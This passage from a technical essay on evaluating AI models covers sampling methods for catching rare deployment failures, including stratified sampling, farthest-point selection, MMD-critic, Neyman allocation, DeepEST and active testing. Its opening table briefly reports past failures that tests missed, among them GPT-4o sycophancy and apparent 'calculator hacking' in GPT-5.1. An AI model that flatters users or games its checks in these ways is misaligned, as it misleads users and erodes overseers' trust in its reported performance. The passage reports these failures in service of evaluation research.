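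The third was an instruction to keep responses short, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. This case comes closest to poor coverage, because the drop appeared on tasks that the first suite lacked. But the first suite may also have been too small. On 100 tasks with a success rate of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a drop of this size could be indistinguishable from noise even if the suite contained the right tasks.

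| Failure | Main reason that tests missed it |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Unmeasured behaviour |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | Unmeasured behaviour |
| Goblins in GPT-5.1 and later models | Unmeasured behaviour, concentrated in 2.5% of responses |
| Three Claude bugs in 2025 | System fault |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | System fault under a rare condition |
| Shorter responses in Claude Code | System fault (a harmful instruction), missed by a narrow suite |

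### Why case reports cannot show how common each cause is

None of these failures is a clear example of a rare prompt or a rare output, but such examples are unlikely to appear here because companies investigate and publish failures that many people notice. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would produce 100 bad responses a day, scattered among users who don't know about one another. Few of them might complain, and engineers might never connect the complaints. There could therefore be many rare failures that are absent from the published cases.

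The accounts also leave out the failures that tests caught before release, so we can't calculate from them how often tests miss each kind of failure. The companies diagnosed the causes themselves afterward, and several causes may overlap. Anthropic found that its three changes looked like one broad decline because they affected different parts of the traffic at different times.

The accounts also don't mention whether clustering played any part in choosing the test prompts. A company could use its own records to measure how far the conversations in which a failure appeared after release were from the nearest prompt in the suite, then compare those distances with the distances for ordinary conversations. If the failing conversations were no further away, distance from the suite would not explain why the tests missed them.

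## Sampling corrections and the experiments that test them

A suite of medoids can miss a failure because the failing prompts lie away from the middle of their cell, because their group is too small to get a prototype, or because the suite has too few tests for a failure that rare. Each problem needs a different change to the sampling. Most of these changes have a drawback, such as making the average score less precise or using tests on odd but harmless prompts.

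### Random members in place of medoids

The simplest change keeps the cells but replaces each medoid with a prompt drawn at random from the same cell. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the weighted estimate is then unbiased, however the tester forms the cells and divides the tests among them, as long as every cell gets at least one test. The cell weights become inverse-probability weights, so in a cell with N prompts and m tests, each tested prompt represents N/m prompts.

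Suppose again that the company's 300 failing prompts lie near the edge of a cell of 40,000 prompts. The medoid will never be one of them, but a randomly chosen member has a 0.75% chance of being one. If it is, the suite's estimated failure rate is 4%. Averaged over many random draws, the estimate is 0.75% of 4%, or 0.03%, which is the true rate.

A random sample of 100 prompts from the whole log would have a higher chance of including a failure, at 3%. The cell contains 4% of the log but gets only one of the 100 tests. Giving it four, in proportion to its size, also raises the chance to about 3%.

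When every cell gets tests in proportion to its size, clustering can only help to find failures. Suppose there are k cells of equal size with one random test in each, and the model fails on a share fⱼ of the prompts in cell j. The chance that every test passes is

(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ) ≤ (1 − e)ᵏ

where e is the overall failure rate. The right-hand side is the chance that k random draws from the whole log all pass. The inequality holds because the geometric mean of a set of numbers never exceeds their ordinary mean. If 1% of prompts fail and they are spread evenly over 100 cells, both methods find a failure 63% of the time. If the failing prompts fill one cell, the clustered sample always finds one, but the random sample still does so only 63% of the time.

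Random members give a noisier average than medoids when scores change gradually within a cell. With only one test per cell, the tester also cannot measure how much scores vary within each cell, and so cannot calculate a standard error in the usual way. Using 50 cells with two tests each makes that calculation possible.

Drawing new members for every run increases coverage over time. The chance of having tested at least one of the 300 failing prompts rises from 0.75% after one run to 14% after 20. But scores will vary partly because the prompts have changed, so a developer may want to keep a fixed suite for tracking progress and add a second that changes with each run.

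### Farthest-point selection

Random members help little when a small group shares a large cell, because most draws from that cell will be common prompts. Raising the power r moves prototypes towards sparse regions, and farthest-point selection approximates the limit in which only the largest distance matters:

1. Start with any prompt.
2. Add the prompt that is furthest from its nearest selected prompt.
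3. Repeat until the suite is full.

This simple procedure guarantees that the largest distance from a prompt to the suite is at most twice the smallest that any codebook of the same size could achieve. Let R be that largest distance after k picks. The k selected prompts and the prompt at distance R are all at least R apart. Any codebook of size k must assign two of these k + 1 prompts to the same prototype, and at least one of the two must be R/2 or more away from it.

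With farthest-point selection, a group at distance D from all other prompts has a representative as soon as R falls below D, whether the group contains one prompt or 300. With squared error, by contrast, a single odd prompt in a log of one million needed to lie about 28S away to get a prototype, where S is the spread of the data.

The same property makes farthest-point selection pick harmless oddities. Suppose the log also contains 1,000 pasted error messages and strings of random characters, each more isolated than the failing group. The method will fill a suite of 100 with these before it reaches the failing group. Nearly all of them will have a weight of about one in a million, so the few other prompts in the suite will determine the average score.

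A tester can reduce the second problem by using the selected points only to define cells, then drawing random members from the cells. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares 13 ways to choose tests, including a method of this kind. That method applies farthest-point selection to an input's risk score instead of its position, so the cells cover the whole range from low to high risk.

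### Adding criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, propose showing people "criticisms" alongside prototypes. Criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, measures the similarity of two points with a function such as

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For N inputs xᵢ and k prototypes yⱼ, the method chooses prototypes that make the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) small:

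MMD² = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(Nk)) Σᵢⱼ K(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/k²) Σᵢⱼ K(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term does not depend on the prototypes. The second favours prototypes that resemble many inputs, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble one another. Unlike quantization error, this objective is minimised when the prototypes have the same distribution as the data.

The witness function shows where the two distributions differ:

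w(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) − (1/k) Σⱼ K(x, yⱼ)

It is positive where the prototypes are too sparse and negative where they are too dense. MMD-critic then chooses a set of criticisms C that maximises

Σ |w(x)| + log det K_C

where the sum runs over the criticisms and K_C is the table of similarities among them. The second term keeps the criticisms diverse. For example, two criticisms with a similarity of 0.5 incur a penalty of log(1 − 0.5²), or about −0.29.

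The witness function alone is a poor way to find small groups. If the company's 300 failing prompts form a tight, distant group without a prototype, w is only about 0.0003 there. A common kind of prompt that makes up 6% of the log but has only five of 100 equally weighted prototypes can have a value of about 0.01, so the first criticism would come from that kind instead. The diversity term then favours prompts unlike the criticisms already chosen, but whether later criticisms reach the failing group depends on γ and on how many criticisms the tester can review.

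Kim and colleagues applied the method to photographs of dog breeds. The criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. These images are unusual, but a model may still identify the breed correctly. Farthest-point selection and a higher r have the same limitation because they also use only the positions of inputs, not the model's results.

In a pilot study, four participants saw six groups of animals and assigned a new image to one of the groups. Their accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with random examples and 56% with all the images. The standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 percentage points, so the advantage over prototypes alone could easily be due to chance. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, also questions the small number of participants. The study tested how well people understood a dataset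 and did not test whether criticisms expose failures.

Criticisms are easy to try when a tester can run 20 or 30 extra prompts. But MMD-critic does not select them at random, so their results should not be included in the estimated failure rate.

### The square-root rule

To estimate a failure rate as precisely as possible, a tester has to decide how unevenly to sample. Let p(x) be the share of prompts of kind x, f(x) the chance that the model fails on one of them, and q(x) the share of tests spent on that kind. With inverse-probability weighting, a failure on a prompt of kind x counts p(x)/q(x) times as much as it would in an ordinary random sample. For n independent tests, the variance of the estimate is

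(1/n) · [Σₓ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − e²]

where e is the true overall rate. Only the sum depends on q. At the minimum, moving a few tests from one kind of prompt to another must leave the sum unchanged to a first approximation, so p(x)² f(x)/q(x)² must be the same for every kind. The best division of tests is therefore

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x)

This is nearly the same as Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics that gives each group tests in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. When each test either passes or fails, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the group's failure rate. This is close to √f when failures are rare.

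Dividing both sides by p(x) shows that the number of tests per prompt should depend only on √f(x). A rare kind of prompt deserves extra tests only if the model fails on it more often, and even a hundredfold higher failure rate justifies only ten times as many tests per prompt. Density alone therefore shouldn't determine the number of tests. In ten dimensions, an optimal codebook has 3.2 times as many prototypes per prompt in a region 1,000 times sparser, which would be the right amount of extra testing only if the model failed ten times as often there.

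Suppose 99.9% of prompts are common ones on which the model fails once in 100,000 times, and the other 0.1% form a small group on which it fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 0.006%, and 1,000 uniformly random tests have only a 6% chance of finding any failure. Neyman allocation puts about 65 of the 1,000 tests in the small group, and the table compares this with other ways to divide them.

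| Tests in the small group | Chance of finding a failure there | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in proportion to size) | 5% | 0.024% |
| 65 (best for the rate) | 96% | 0.011% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.014% |
| 900 | over 99.9% | 0.032% |

The best division of tests between the two groups makes finding a failure in the small group almost certain, but the estimated failure rate still has a standard error nearly twice the true rate. About 94% of the remaining variance comes from the common prompts, where a single failure among 935 tests would add 0.11 percentage points to the estimate. A tester who mainly wants examples of failures should put more tests in the small group than a tester who wants the rate.

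If the model failed as rarely on the small group as on common prompts, allocating 500 tests to that group would double the variance with no benefit. Testers rarely know the failure rates in advance, so they need a risk signal, an easy-to-obtain measurement that predicts where the model will fail.

### DeepEST

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested this approach on image classifiers with a method called DeepEST. Its risk signals include the model's confidence in its answer and measures of how far the model's internal activations on an image are from those on its training images. DeepEST picks the first test image at random. For each later pick, it follows the risk signal with probability 0.8, so that it can explore clusters of suspicious images, and otherwise picks at random. It corrects each result for the image's chance of being selected.

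The experiments covered five model-dataset pairs. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs of objects). Each run sampled 200 of 10,000 images, and the table gives averages over 30 runs. "Combined" is a version of DeepEST that uses both confidence and distance. The last two columns give the ratio of the estimated accuracy's mean squared error to that of random sampling, so values below 1 are better.

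| Model and dataset | True accuracy | Errors found, random | Errors found, confidence | Errors found, combined | Squared error, confidence | Squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
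| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Guerriero and colleagues summarise their results as 5 to 30 times more mispredictions than existing methods, with similar estimates of accuracy. On the three most accurate models, the confidence version found 7 to 24 times as many as random sampling, and up to 32 times as many as an older method that tries to choose a representative sample. On the two least accurate models, it found only two to three times as many as random sampling. It also estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling in all five cases. The combined version found fewer errors but gave more precise estimates than random sampling in three cases.

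The gain was largest where failures were rarest, which is encouraging for safety testing. But even the most accurate model failed on about 1% of images, 32 times the failure rate in the company's log.

### DeepSample

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on 11 models. Nine were classifiers, three each for MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and two predicted steering angles for self-driving cars. For the classifiers, the risk signals were confidence and two measures of distance from the training data. One of the distance measures, likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), measures rarity directly. It is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of the training data around an input's activations.

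The table gives the average number of misclassified images among 200 tests.

| Sampling method | Risk signal | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | None | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Proportional to the signal | Confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| Proportional to the signal | Rarity (LSA) | 25.4 | 63.5 | 110.2 |
| Stratified | Confidence | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| DeepEST | Confidence | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |
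| DeepEST | Rarity (LSA) | 35.9 | 69.2 | 119.9 |

Rarity helped find errors, but confidence was much more useful. Across 270 combinations of model, method and sample size, confidence found the most errors 243 times and LSA only eight times. Confidence was not available for the steering models, where LSA was compared with two signals that measured how badly another network reconstructed each image. LSA found the most large errors there in 52 of 60 combinations. So density can be useful when no better signal is available, but its value depends on the task.

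The methods that found the most failures did not give the best estimates. The stratified method groups inputs with similar signals and applies Neyman allocation, using the spread of the signal in place of the unknown spread of the results. It was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, while random sampling was among them in 12 and DeepEST in none. For testers who want both to find failures and to get good estimates, Guerriero and colleagues recommend sampling in proportion to the signal, which did well at finding failures and kept the estimates fairly stable.

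### Tests on language models

Asgari and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with 17 language models fine-tuned to classify computer code. The tasks were to detect duplicated functions, security vulnerabilities, or comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut. Measures of the model's uncertainty worked well for finding failures early, and measures of distance in the model's internal representations gave more robust estimates of accuracy. This broadly agrees with the results on image classifiers, although performance varied a lot between tasks and models. Many of these models failed on more than 30% of inputs, and none of the tasks involved writing free text.

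In Liu and colleagues' method for testing models that generate answers, a smaller, cheaper model answers every question ten times, and the tester sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers differ in meaning. The tester then decides how many questions to grade from each group using an approximation to Neyman allocation, which substitutes the smaller model's agreement with itself for the unknown failure rate. On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than random sampling for the same precision. With GPT-5.4 Nano as the smaller model and GPT-5.4 as the target, grading 22 science questions chosen this way gave the same precision as grading 30 chosen at random.

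On one benchmark, averaged over five sample sizes, dividing the tests in proportion to group size reduced the mean squared error by 9% compared with random sampling. The approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by 16%, and a perfect Neyman allocation, which requires knowing the results in advance, reduced it by 17%. With 100 tests, the approximate allocation had a lower error than the perfect one, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The gains are modest because failures on these benchmarks are common and spread across all the groups. By contrast, in the example with a 5% group and a one-in-100,000 group, the best division cuts the squared error by about 80%.

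Estimating how much of an online platform's content breaks the rules is closer to the problem of rare failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) samples items according to a risk score and corrects for the uneven selection. It uses the score only to choose items, and a language model separately decides whether each item breaks the rules. A mistaken score can therefore make the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

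None of these experiments measured how many kinds of rare failure each method exposed in a general-purpose chatbot. There is strong evidence that risk signals find more failures in classifiers, but it is still a guess that they would also find more of the one-in-a-million failures in language models.

### Stratified replay of old conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling in OpenAI's simulations to replay more of the old conversations likely to cause misbehaviour, then correcting for the resulting bias. They have not tested this, but a simple calculation shows why it is appealing.

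In their example, a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. If a classifier that takes little compute marked 1% of old conversations as risky, and that 1% included 90% of the failures, replaying 500,000 of the risky conversations would produce 4.5 failures on average. The chance of seeing at least one would be 99%, compared with 9.5% for a million random conversations. The average of 4.5 is still below the ten failures that Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would need.

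If the classifier misses every failure, the other 500,000 tests, drawn from the unmarked conversations, still have about a 5% chance of finding one, which is half the chance that random sampling offered. Each failure found there would add two per million conversations to the estimated failure rate, about 20 times the true rate.

The classifier is the hard part, because past failures may be little help in predicting new ones. OpenAI's hard prompts missed the rise in extremist responses, and a classifier trained on the same past failures might put the conversations that led to those responses in the low-risk group.

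### When the risk signal is wrong

A mistaken signal does the most damage when it leaves a large part of the log almost untested. Suppose a risk score marks 99% of prompts as safe, so the tester gives them only ten of 1,000 tests, but the model fails on 1% of these prompts. All ten tests will pass about 90% of the time, and the estimated failure rate for this part will be zero. If one test fails, it will count as 9.9% of the whole log, about ten times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased over many repetitions, but a single run will usually put the failure rate too low and occasionally far too high.

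*DeepSample* reports errors of this kind for a method that first chose a group of inputs according to the group's total risk and then drew an input from it at random. The method's estimates were often close to the truth, but they jumped whenever the model failed on an input that the signal had marked as safe, such as one with high confidence. With some datasets and signals, its most precise estimates came from the smallest samples.

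Active testing, which chooses tests one at a time, has the same weakness. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) adapts it to language models with a correction called LURE. *ProEval* (2026) gives the weight that LURE assigns to the m-th of M tests from a pool of N:

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

Here q is the chance of choosing that prompt at that step. With uniformly random choices, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the pool is large and a prompt's q is a hundredth of that value, its weight is about 100. When Liu and colleagues applied LURE to generated answers, it did not beat random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. The low-compute model was often confident on prompts where the target model was not, and their large weights dominated the estimate.

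Reserving some tests for random sampling limits the damage. In DeepEST, a fifth of the picks are random on average, so no failure can get more than about five times its ordinary weight. In the example with 1,000 tests, drawing 200 at random from the whole log and dividing the other 800 as before would give the supposedly safe part about 206 tests. The chance of seeing no failures there would fall from 90% to 13%, and each failure would count as about 0.5% of the log.

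Weighting cannot correct a sample if the tester doesn't know the chances of selection. Human graders often see conversations because a user complained or a filter flagged them. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) imitates this by selecting rejected responses at about twice the rate of others and then treating the sample as random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. If the true rejection rate were 1%, the estimate from such a sample would be almost 2%, however large the sample was.

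False reassurance is even more likely when a risk signal decides whether any testing happens. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) used an automatic checker to monitor a classifier of handwritten digits. People would label a sample only if the checker estimated accuracy below 80% or more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release. After three rounds, the researchers swapped the correct labels of 2s and 7s, which reduced true accuracy from 86% to about 70%. The checker still estimated 86% to 87% in each of the next five rounds, so it never triggered labeling.

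A second checker also used information from outside the model about which digits users could enter on each form. It estimated 68% in the first round after the change and triggered a DeepEST sample, which gave 71%. A small random sample taken on a fixed schedule could also have revealed the drop, without a checker having to detect it first.
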